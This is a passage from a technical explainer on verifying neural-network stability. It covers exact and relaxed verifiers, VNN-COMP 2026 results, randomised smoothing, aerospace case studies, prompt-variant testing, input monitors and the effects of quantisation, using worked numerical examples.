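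Marabou, a solver developed from an earlier one called Reluplex, also gives exact answers but searches differently. The user adds the condition y ≤ 0.4, and the solver checks whether any input in the box satisfies all the conditions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input requires, and corrects such mismatches as it searches. In the example, it could try x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.4, h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.2, which gives y = 0.4. The ReLU requires h2 = 0.1, and correcting it raises y to 0.5, which violates the added condition. If corrections don't produce an answer, the solver splits the ReLU into its two cases. Here neither case has a solution, so no error in the box can remove the alert.

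Each method also has a largest input error for which it can still prove that the alert survives:

| Method | Lower limit on y for errors up to 0.1 | Certifies errors below | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Lipschitz bound of 6 | 0.3 | 0.083 | No |
| Interval propagation | 0.3 | 0.083 | No |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | 0.45 | 0.11 | No |
| Exact analysis | 0.5 | 0.125 | Yes |

All four are sound. For errors between 0.11 and 0.125, only exact analysis gives the right answer, and the others are inconclusive.

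Many tools search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. An adversarial attack does this by following the gradient towards the worst output. From (0.8, 0.3), a single step of 0.1 in each input leads to (0.7, 0.4), where y = 0.5. Failing to find a flip does not prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. The search does show that the minimum of y is at most 0.5, and relaxation shows that it is at least 0.45, so together they narrow the minimum to a range of 0.05 without exact analysis.

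### Why exact answers become expensive

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two predictions. Linear relaxation takes more, because its tightest version traces each uncertain hidden value back to the inputs. As the network grows, the computation for both methods increases at a manageable rate, but their bounds become less accurate.

The problem with exact methods is the amount of computation they require. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of possible cases, so k of them can produce 2^k cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either-or choices as the cause of exponential growth in the search. The experimental networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system described earlier, have 300 ReLUs each. If every ReLU could be in either state, there would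 be about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Solvers rarely face that many. In the small network, the interval calculation determined in advance whether h1 was active, which left only one ReLU to split. A smaller input box leaves fewer ReLUs uncertain, which is one reason proofs tend to cover very small perturbations. Branch-and-bound methods reduce the splitting further. They compute a relaxed limit and split an uncertain ReLU only if that limit is too weak, then repeat the process on each half until the limit is good enough. β-CROWN does this on a graphics processor and can handle many halves at once.

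No known method avoids the exponential worst case, and there is good reason to think none will. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that encode 3-SAT logic puzzles as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

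A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In another of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen compared seven-layer image classifiers with wider versions of the same design, giving a leading verifier 1,000 seconds per image. Widening one type of network raised the share of images left unsettled from 6.6% to 14.3%, but the share stayed at 1.3% for another type, which was trained to withstand perturbations four times as large.

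### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, not including Marabou, and a main track of 3,373 cases. Each case consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the relaxation and branch-and-bound methods above and settled 3,164 cases, or 94%. Almost a third of the cases come from a single benchmark with very small networks, and without that benchmark the share is 91%.

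These are the winner's results on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
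| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (one-bit weights) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Analysis of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017. *Reluplex* (2017) described these networks as ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse, and some of the original proofs took days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and the winning tool often needed only about two seconds.

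The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 cases unsettled. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU. The VGGNet16 result also looks better than it is, because it covers only 18 cases, some of which perturb a single pixel. The transformer cases let every pixel value change by 1/255 of its range, which is hardly visible.

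These percentages show where verification reaches its limit, but they don't estimate how often it would succeed on a typical network, because the organisers of several benchmarks chose difficult cases. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out images that the basic CROWN method could verify. Kaulen deliberately included images on which the winning tool had already failed.

Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. In Kaulen's benchmark, the classifier for colour images with perturbations of up to 8/255 was right on 57% of test images, and both right and provably stable on 35%.

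safeNLP is the only language benchmark in the main track. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a very small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, uses them to assign the sentence to one of two classes. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, but the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model.

Software that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers. The organisers penalised the tool NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum 58 times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even the winner got one penalty, on a benchmark whose creators had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Wrong proofs are also hard to catch, because the competition's rules count a claim that a property holds as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Under this rule, the tool Act scored full marks on the transformers,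 with 200 claimed proofs against the winner's 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so we can't tell from the scores whether the other 77 proofs are right. I would not count them as established, since the organisers penalised Act ten times elsewhere.

 

Rounding also complicates verification, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a deployed network rounds at every step. A counterexample very close to the decision boundary may therefore pass the check in one program and fail it in another. The organisers fixed one reference program and accepted output differences of up to 0.0001 without penalty, which makes the scores reproducible. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle borderline cases for every implementation.

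### Random noise instead of the worst case

A proof for a box does not apply to inputs outside it, and real sensor noise has no fixed limit. Suppose the errors in the two readings are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each error exceeds 0.1 in size about 32% of the time, so about 53% of the noisy inputs leave the certified box. Most of these still trigger the alert. Near (0.8, 0.3), y equals x1 − 3·x2 + 1, so the noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1² + 3²) = 0.316. The margin of 0.5 is 1.58 times that, and a Gaussian variable falls at least that far below its mean 5.7% of the time. Accounting for the crease in the surface raises the share of lost alerts to about 5.9%.

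The network is therefore stable in the worst case for errors up to 0.1, but it loses about 6% of its alerts under noise of standard deviation 0.1. Worst-case stability means that no perturbation in a stated set changes the decision, while probabilistic stability means that the chance of a flip stays below a stated limit when perturbations follow a stated distribution. The chance of a flip depends heavily on that distribution. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 cuts the flips to about 0.08%, and noise that never exceeds 0.1 causes none.

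A developer can estimate the chance of a flip by adding random noise to the input many times and counting. If the true chance is p, then n independent draws all leave the decision unchanged with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of a thousand randomly drawn input fluctuations changes the prediction, this suggests that the chance of a change is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a change. The size of the network affects only the time per draw, so sampling remains possible on networks far too large for exact proofs.

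Small samples can easily mislead anyone who ignores the upper limit. In the example, the alert disappears in one case out of 17, but ten draws show no flip 54% of the time. The formula's upper limit for ten draws without a flip is 26%, which is correctly above the actual rate.

The limit is only as accurate as the noise model, and it requires independent draws. SobolBox, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, instead spreads its test points evenly and then searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, a method its author describes as unsound. The other tools refuted few of these claims. The organisers accepted 204 of them and penalised two of SobolBox's answers. Both penalties were on a benchmark of image generators, where the winner found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10. This is a respectable record for a search, but it doesn't give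 the probability that the next claim is right.

Randomised smoothing uses noise to obtain a worst-case guarantee. Instead of running the network once, the system adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority decision. If the network raises the alert on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the majority decision cannot change under any input shift with a length below

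R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. Length means straight-line distance.

The formula comes from the worst case. For a given p, the network that loses its majority under the smallest shift has a decision boundary that is a straight line at right angles to the shift. This boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original input. When the shifted input reaches it, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so there is no longer a majority. Any other network with the same p keeps its majority under shifts at least as large, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or layers.

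With σ = 0.1, the small network raises the alert on 94.1% of noisy copies, so R is about 0.156. The developer has to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If 941 of 1,000 copies raise the alert, that limit is about 92.7% at 95% confidence, and R falls to 0.145. Even if all 1,000 copies raise the alert, R can't exceed 0.275. Using 100,000 copies would increase this maximum only to about 0.40.

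Straight-line distance also differs from the largest change in any single input value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 1/255 shifts the image by a straight-line distance of 0.22. A radius that seems large can therefore allow very little change per pixel.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, and the network on its own may be much less stable. Suppose the small network had a defect that removed the alert within a tiny disc of radius 0.001, centred 0.01 away from (0.8, 0.3). Only about one noisy copy in 20,000 would land in the disc, so R would barely change, but an input error of 0.01 could flip the network's own prediction. If a developer certifies the vote but deploys the network alone to save computing time, the guarantee does not apply to the deployed system. To keep the guarantee, the system has to add the noise and take the vote for every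 prediction. With 1,000 copies, the network has to run 1,000 times per prediction, and there is still a small chance that the sampled vote differs from the true majority.

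## Showing stability across the operating conditions

A proof of stability covers one input and a small region around it, but an operating domain contains too many inputs to list. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) warns that a network in operation will very probably receive inputs far from any known one, and that such local proofs guarantee nothing there.

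Adding test inputs works only for very small networks. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and each proof covers errors of up to 0.05, so it applies to a box 0.1 wide. With two inputs, 100 boxes can fill the domain. With five inputs it takes 100,000, so 1,000 proofs would cover at most 1% of the volume. For the 216 loads in the Airbus networks, 1,000 proofs would cover a fraction of about 10⁻²¹³.

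Measuring coverage by volume overstates the difficulty, because most combinations of inputs never occur. The loads on an aircraft tend to rise and fall together, and most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a runway. But the calculation rules out the idea that a large test set's boxes touch one another and so cover the domain.

### Beyond the test points

An alternative is to partition the domain into cells and verify each cell as a whole. This is easy for the small network. Suppose both readings range from 0 to 1, with errors of up to 0.1 in each, and we divide the domain into 100 square cells. A cell passes if every input in it, and every noisy version of those inputs, leads to the same decision. Exact analysis shows that 62 cells pass, 9 with the alert on and 53 with it off. With cells 0.01 wide, about 72% pass, but there are 10,000 to verify.

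No partition can raise that share above 73.3%, because the other 26.7% of the domain is a band so close to the decision boundary that a permitted error can change the decision, as it can near the boundary of any classifier. A more accurate sensor would narrow the band. If errors were at most 0.01, it would cover 2.7% of the domain. An honest stability claim for a classifier includes the location of this band and how often the system will operate in it.

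Partitioning remains feasible for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input networks for ACAS Xu. Ten divisions per input give 100,000 cells, and at two seconds per cell, checking them all would take a little over two days. A verifier can also start with large cells and split only those it cannot decide. Neither approach helps with images, because even two divisions per pixel value produce far too many cells to check.

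A verifier can also check a global property, which compares any two inputs instead of starting from a known one. An example is "any two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each reading give outputs within 0.4 of each other". The small network satisfies this because its true Lipschitz constant is 4. To check such a property on a larger network, a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and search for a pair of inputs that violates it. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the verifier can fix the state of only a few of them in advance because the inputs are not confined to a small box around a known input.

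In the third, statistical option, the developer draws test inputs at random from the conditions in which the model will operate, and a verifier determines whether the prediction is stable at each one. If 1,000 sampled inputs are all stable, the sampling limit given earlier implies with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of operational inputs are unstable, whatever the number of input dimensions. However, any unstable inputs could all come from landings at one airport in low sun, and a pilot who flies there every evening would encounter them much more often.

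### Choosing the noise and the test cases

Each of these arguments depends on a description of the errors that will occur. When sensors report values over time, the same percentage error can mean a single glitch, an offset in one sensor throughout, or a disturbance in all the sensors at once. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) tested several such patterns on networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine's remaining life. In one set of tests, the noise was 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the mean. The paper leaves out the results for noise in every feature at every time step because they took too much computation.

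The omitted pattern is the broadest, and an electrical fault common to all the sensors could produce it. A developer who verifies only the patterns the tool can handle would have to show that the others don't occur in service. The paper also uses "global" for results over 100 consecutive time steps, which cover much less than an operating domain.

A random test set can miss most combinations of operating conditions. For example, a landing camera with six operating parameters, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 729 possible combinations. One is the nominal case, with everything normal, 12 are edge cases with one unusual parameter, and the remaining 716 are corner cases with two or more. If each parameter is unusual 5% of the time, independently of the others, corner cases make up only 3.3% of operation. A random test set of 1,000 images would contain about 33 of them, so most of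 the 716 combinations would not appear.

The developer therefore has to select corner cases deliberately. A list of 18 cases can include every pair of parameter values, although it will miss many combinations of three. The developer also needs to report these cases separately, because mixing them with the random ones distorts the estimated share of stable inputs.

Galibert and colleagues describe one way to obtain such cases, which they call corpus amplification. The developer adds perturbed copies to the test set, using the definition of the operating domain to control the changes. For images, they distinguish perturbations at several levels, from single pixels to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. Pixel noise is the easiest of these to express as a box around an input. A vehicle on the runway changes many pixels by large amounts in a particular pattern, so proofs for small pixel errors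 don't cover it.

The consortium also tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative, and identified more than fifteen factors that affect this judgement. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors. They gave useful information on tables and images but not on numerical representations of speech, and the consortium concluded that all the methods need careful expert analysis. The statistical argument above requires a representative sample, so at present it rests partly on expert judgement.

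Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests starting with networks that have a few sensor inputs, each a single number with a stated minimum and maximum. For some of these, a developer can test the domain at high resolution. Cofer also mentions rounding each input to a value in the training data before it reaches the network. If the small network's readings are rounded to two decimal places, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, and a computer can quickly check them all. A tiny sensor error can still move a reading to the next permitted value, but the developer can look up the effect of every such step.

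### Bearing life and aircraft loads

Collins Aerospace and EASA applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate is used for maintenance on the ground. The network's input is a window of condition indicators, numbers that track a bearing's wear over time. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at successive positions along this input.

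In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wrote stability and monotonicity as global requirements, then replaced each with a set of local ones at the test data points. Monotonicity matters because an indicator of growing damage should not lead to a longer predicted life. A network could violate this and still be stable if its prediction rose only slightly.

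The verification first used abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation, to try to prove that a requirement held. Simulation then searched for counterexamples. A case stayed unresolved if there was neither a proof nor a counterexample. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. They left it to later work to show that local requirements can stand in for global ones and to bound the resulting error mathematically. Generalizing from the test points to the operating domain therefore still rests on an assumption.

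Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the estimator in *Benchmark* as a test problem for verification tools, with stability and monotonicity among its requirements. The version Ladner and colleagues describe has three networks and perturbs between 2 and 16 input values by 5% to 40%. Even the largest perturbation leaves the other values in the window exact, so the benchmark represents faults in a few readings better than it represents general sensor noise. EASA names scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs.

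Airbus's study of structural loads has more complete figures. Ducoffe and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 165 units each. As described earlier, each of the 216 loads could vary by 5%, and all 81 predicted stresses had to stay within their limits. Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling around each input, which was slow and incomplete. The new procedure applies an adversarial attack first, then CROWN to the inputs that survive, and exact mixed-integer analysis to any that remain. These are the results at 1,000 test points for two versions of the network:

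| | Trained for 2 passes through the data | Trained for 500 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterexample found by attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved stable by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved stable by exact analysis | 4 | 23 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 |
| Total time | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time with exact analysis alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The attack found every unstable point, so exact analysis only had to confirm the last few stable ones. Longer training did not improve stability and made the proofs slower. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that stability has to be part of the training objective. They describe the networks as research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus intends to use.

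According to Ducoffe and colleagues, the test points follow the same distribution as the training data and represent the operating domain. If one treats them as a random sample, the local results support the estimate that between 41% and 47% of operational inputs would violate the property in the first network, at 95% confidence. Ducoffe and colleagues themselves claim less, noting that a finite number of points cannot prove stability over a continuous domain.

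Much of the 44% violation rate may come from the property itself. Suppose one load contributes 300 to a stress and another contributes −200, giving a total of 100. Errors of 5% in each load can move the total by 15 + 10 = 25, but the property allows a change of only 5, so even an exact physical formula would violate it. The property also lets the load errors vary independently, and a shared calibration error or a real manoeuvre might never produce the worst combination. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples among predictions above 10, where the percentage limit applies, and suggest investigating looser limits.

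The rate is also high because one unstable stress is enough to fail the whole input. If each of the 81 predictions were stable 99.3% of the time, independently of the rest, all of them would be stable for only 57% of inputs. In reality, the failures are concentrated in certain stresses, which a developer could improve first. A single pass rate for the whole network would not show which stresses these are.

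### A satellite fault detector

Reaction wheels turn a satellite by spinning a heavy disc, and their bearings wear out. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) examines software that looks for signs of four kinds of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. The software estimates friction from the wheel's speed and torque, then summarises sudden changes in friction in two histograms. These go to two neural networks, one for fault C and one for fault D. Each network has a single hidden layer of ten ReLU units, small enough for the verifier Marabou to reach a definite answer in every case.

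Domain experts chose six perturbations of the original measurements: Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, a slow drift, missing data, and a change of scale. These are more realistic than a box around each histogram, but Marabou requires limits on the histograms, and no available tool could compute those limits through the Python code between the measurements and the histograms.

Longuet and colleagues therefore perturbed each series of measurements ten times, computed the ten histograms, and recorded the lowest and highest value in each bin. They used Marabou to check every histogram within these limits. The result is exact for the limits but only approximate for the original noise. If ten independent draws determine the range for a bin, an eleventh has a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside it, provided no two values are equal. Equal values, which are common in histograms, lower this chance,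 but each additional bin gives the new histogram another chance to fall outside. It would take 199 draws to reduce the chance for a single bin to 1%. Longuet and colleagues stopped at ten because further draws changed the limits little and sharply increased the running time.

The limits can also be too wide because they let each bin vary independently, so a counterexample from Marabou may be a histogram that no series of measurements could produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out some real perturbations and includes some unrealistic ones. A network with a "proved" result can therefore still be unstable under real perturbations, and a "violated" result can be a false alarm.

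The study considered only series that the software had classified correctly. Both networks withstood uniform noise better than Gaussian noise of similar strength, and Poisson noise was the hardest to withstand. Slow drift made little difference, and for most fault classes missing data didn't either, even though the tests removed up to half of the measurements. Changing the scale by more than 2% strongly affected the results. Such an error could come from a badly calibrated sensor, and averaging more readings would not remove it.

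Many of these changes affected only the urgency level. When Longuet and colleagues checked only whether the network still detected the fault, every result improved, including those for changes of scale. But under strong Poisson noise, they found a possible missed detection for every fault. An operator who mainly needs a warning could accept a change from "urgent" to "very urgent", so the system's requirements, not the network's list of classes, should determine which decision has to remain stable.

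Longuet and colleagues also looked beyond individual inputs, for conditions on the histogram that would guarantee a particular class for fault C. They combined limits on each bin with limits on a weighted sum, in which each bin's value is multiplied by its position. For the lowest urgency level, C1, the weighted sum had to lie between 1.32 and 1.83. They proved that every histogram meeting the conditions receives class C1, however far it is from any test case. They found similar conditions for the highest level, C3, and for the absence of fault C, but not for the middle level, C2, or for any level of fault D.

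These proved regions come closer to supporting a claim about the operating domain than a thousand separate boxes would. However, they apply to histograms and don't cover the software that produces them. That software divides the measurements wherever friction seems to change abruptly, so a small disturbance could add or remove a dividing point and change the histogram much more than it changed the measurements.

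### Comparing three kinds of method

The preliminary assessment by Galibert and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its ratings on stability, also covers other properties and a third group of methods. These empirical methods rely partly on human judgement and include field trials and expert review of outputs, whereas statistical methods calculate measures on test data. Part of their comparison is as follows:

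| | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a finished model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistical methods |
| Reachability: which outputs or system states are possible | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large networks | Human intervention needed | Possible by sampling | Possible, but only locally |

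Galibert and colleagues also found that current technology can mostly verify stability and robustness only as local properties, except for some networks with few inputs. The Airbus and bearing studies are consistent with this, since both verified test points. The satellite study suggests that the exception is slightly wider, because its network received a histogram computed from a long series of measurements. A developer who wants proofs over a domain might do better to design a compact input than to wait for faster verifiers.

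The consortium tried its methods on open-source cases and on aviation tasks, including ACAS Xu and the visual inspection of aircraft for damage such as dents and lightning strikes. It concluded that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness can be applied in practice and that developers should combine methods. Its conclusion doesn't mean that the tested networks were stable enough to approve.

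A developer can examine far more of the domain for ACAS Xu than for the inspection task. ACAS Xu has a few numerical inputs and a table of correct answers, so the developer can compare the network with the table entry by entry. Inspection images have no such table. The consortium set a target of 95% accuracy for the inspection task and asked how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed. If dents in poor light make up 5% of the test images, a network that misses all of them but classifies every other image correctly reaches the target, even though it fails completely under one operating condition.

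For collision avoidance, proofs can also cover a region that engineers define by quantities such as the aircraft's separation and direction of flight. Cofer reports a Marabou analysis of a Boeing network. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the other aircraft. It did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Adding noise to a list of test encounters might never have revealed this failure, because such a test compares the network's action with its action on a nearby input, not with the correct action.

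### Prompts without a distance

These methods start from a bounded domain and a measure of small changes, and language models have neither. A prompt can be almost any text. The developer can list intended uses but cannot use minimum and maximum values to separate permitted prompts from others, and users will often combine topics in ways that nobody listed, so a claim of stability "throughout the operating domain" has no definite meaning.

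The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Another option, used in the safeNLP benchmark described earlier, is to measure the distance between the lists of numbers that a language model produces for two sentences. But a small box around one such list may contain the list for a sentence with the opposite meaning, or for no real sentence except the original.

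A practical test begins with a set of variants that people judge to be equivalent. It might include paraphrases, a different order of answer options, or changes of layout such as extra line breaks. Ten layout choices with three settings each give 59,049 versions of every question, so the tester can sample from them at random and estimate how often the answer changes. The result applies only to that set of variants, and a rare layout that always causes a wrong answer would probably be missing from the sample.

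Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of stability. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two layouts and gets 80% right each time. It may miss the same 200 questions in both layouts or a completely different 200 in each. In the second case, 400 questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although average accuracy stays at 80%. A useful test compares the answers question by question and counts these changes.

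Two controls make it easier to interpret the number of answers that change after a paraphrase. The tester should repeat the unchanged prompt, because many language models choose their words partly at random. If 6% of answers change on repetition and 8% change after a paraphrase, the wording may account for only a small part of the instability. Someone should also check that the paraphrases preserve the prompt's meaning, particularly if another language model wrote them, because a changed answer may be correct if the meaning has changed.

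Sample size can also be misleading. One hundred paraphrases of each of ten questions produce 1,000 answers but cover only ten questions. These answers can show fairly accurately how stable the model is on those ten questions, but they provide little evidence of how stable it will be on others. Testing more questions with a few variants each would usually give better support for a claim about general use. The tester would still have to decide which questions represent general use, and that decision is partly arbitrary without a defined domain.

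### Monitoring the inputs in service

All these analyses assume that service conditions match the stated domain and noise. An input monitor checks this assumption while the system runs. The simplest monitor is the range check described earlier, which finds outliers but not novelties. More elaborate monitors compare new inputs with the training data. Cofer lists one candidate, SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), but gives no error rates for it. Before deployment, SCOD estimates which changes to the network's parameters the training data would rule out. In service, it flags inputs whose predictions depend heavily on the parameters that the data left uncertain.

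A monitor can raise a false alarm in normal conditions or miss a departure from them. Suppose the small network is approved for Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.1, the network loses far more of its alerts, as calculated earlier. A monitor could calculate the variance of 21 successive readings from one sensor while the true value is steady, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds twice the approved variance. It would raise a false alarm for 0.5% of such sets of readings and miss the doubled standard deviation in 3.2% of them.

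At one reading per second, that means a false alarm about every 70 minutes, often enough that a crew would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Using 41 readings lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.02%, or one about every 65 hours, and the miss rate to 0.35%, but the monitor responds more slowly because it needs twice as many readings. Neither version would detect a constant offset, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the variance unchanged. The satellite networks were sensitive to scale errors, so a monitor for them would have to check calibration as well as noise.

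Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real departures are rare. If the noise doubles in one window out of 10,000, the 21-reading monitor gives about 50 false alarms for each correct one. Interpreting the rates in a test report therefore requires an estimate of how often the conditions change in service.

The proved conditions for the satellite's fault classes could also act as a monitor, although Longuet and colleagues don't propose this use. The onboard software would check whether each new histogram meets the conditions for the class the network predicted. Among the correctly classified histograms in the study, 11% of the C1 cases, 1.3% of the cases without fault C and none of the C3 cases fall outside the conditions. The monitor would have raised false alarms at these rates on that data, and may raise more on new data because Longuet and colleagues set the limits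 using the same histograms. The monitor could not confirm any C2 or D result.

The monitor's miss rate is harder to measure. An unfamiliar fault could produce a histogram that meets all the C1 conditions, and the network would then give a stable but wrong answer without triggering an alarm. To measure how often this happens, a developer needs examples of unfamiliar faults, but the only ones available are those somebody has already thought of. For example, testing a camera monitor on fog and rain measures its miss rate only for fog and rain.

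A monitor that checks the network's output can catch some of these cases. Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup program each planned a way to avoid another aircraft. A separate component predicted where each plan would lead and selected which one to fly. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. The monitor doesn't need to recognise an unusual input, but it must predict the consequences accurately enough, and early enough, for the backup plan still to work.

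## Converting and compressing a finished model

Developers convert a trained model to run on its target machine, and often compress it too. These steps can change the parameters that the model's stability proofs depend on. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls preserving performance guarantees through these steps a fundamental requirement.

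### What each step changes

Converting a model's file should not change its formulas, but two programs may define the same operation differently. For example, they may shrink a camera image by different rules, so the converted network receives slightly different pixels.

Operator fusion merges consecutive operations so that the processor moves less data. Suppose one step computes 3x + 1 and the next halves the result. A fused version computes 1.5x + 0.5 in one step. The two versions are mathematically equal, but the fused one skips an intermediate rounding, so the last digits of the results can differ.

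A change of arithmetic also affects rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Processors often keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

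Pruning changes the function that the network computes. Removing the hidden unit h2 from the small network leaves y = 2·h1. At the input (0.8, 0.3), the output rises from 0.9 to 1.0, and the alert stays on. At (0.9, 0.65), it rises from −0.05 to 0.5, and the system raises a false alert. Developers often train a pruned network further to repair such errors, which also changes the remaining weights.

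### Storing a weight with fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight w by a whole number q and one shared step size s, called the scale:

q = round(w / s), and the network then uses w′ = s × q

Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, q runs from −127 to 127, so s is 1/127, or about 0.0079. A weight of 0.35 becomes 44 steps, or 0.3465, an error of 0.0035. With 4 bits, q runs from −7 to 7, so s is 1/7. The same weight becomes 2 steps, or 0.286, an error of 0.064. The rounding error is at most half a step in both cases, but a step is about 18 times larger with 4 bits than with 8.

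That limit applies only to weights inside the range the whole numbers can cover. Suppose a developer stores the small network with 3 bits and a scale of 0.5. Three bits can represent the whole numbers from −4 to 3, so the weights can run from −2 to 1.5. The weights 1 and −1 and the bias −1 fit exactly. The output weight 2 would need the number 4, so the converter stores 3, the nearest available number, and the weight becomes 1.5. This clipping error of 0.5 is twice the largest possible rounding error.

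A scale of 2/3 would represent the 2 exactly but would turn every 1 into 0.67 or 1.33. Quantisation tools reduce this conflict by giving each small group of weights its own scale, so one large weight makes the rounding coarser only within its group. Some tools also round the intermediate values that pass between layers. The error then depends on the input, so comparing the stored weights is no longer enough to find it.

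With the weight at 1.5, the small network computes y = 1.5·h1 − h2. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the output is 0.65 and the alert stays on, so a test on this input would pass.

### Four ways to compare two models

A developer who reports that the compressed model "behaves the same" could mean at least four things:

| Comparison | What has to hold | Small network with 1.5 in place of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
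| Equal accuracy | Both models get the same share of a test set right | Depends on the test set |
| Equal decisions | Both models make the same decision for every input in a region | Fails: at (0.7, 0.4) only the original raises the alert |
| Bounded output difference | The outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a region | Holds with ε = 0.5 for readings between 0 and 1 |
| Preserved property | A stated requirement that the trained model met still holds | "Errors of up to 0.1 around (0.8, 0.3) leave the alert on" fails |

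If the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two versions of the small network make different decisions for 5.2% of inputs. All of these are lost alerts, almost a fifth of those the original would raise. A test set of 20 random inputs would still show no difference 35% of the time.

As with input noise, a small difference in output can change the decision when the output lies close to the threshold. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found pairs of networks that met a bound on the output difference and still classified some inputs differently. Two networks can also make the same decision with quite different outputs, since 0.5 and 2.0 both raise the alert.

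If a model's decision is stable within a region, and the converted model makes the same decisions as the original throughout that region, then the converted model's decision is stable there too. Other properties need separate checks. For example, if a prediction must rise with a bearing's wear indicator, a conversion that doubled every output would preserve that property, even though the predictions would be useless.

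### Adding the input error to the model difference

An earlier example added a limit on the effect of sensor noise to a limit on the effect of conversion. To derive the general rule, let f be the trained model, g the inference model, x the true input and x′ the input that the sensor delivers. Adding and subtracting f(x′) splits the total change into two parts:

g(x′) − f(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

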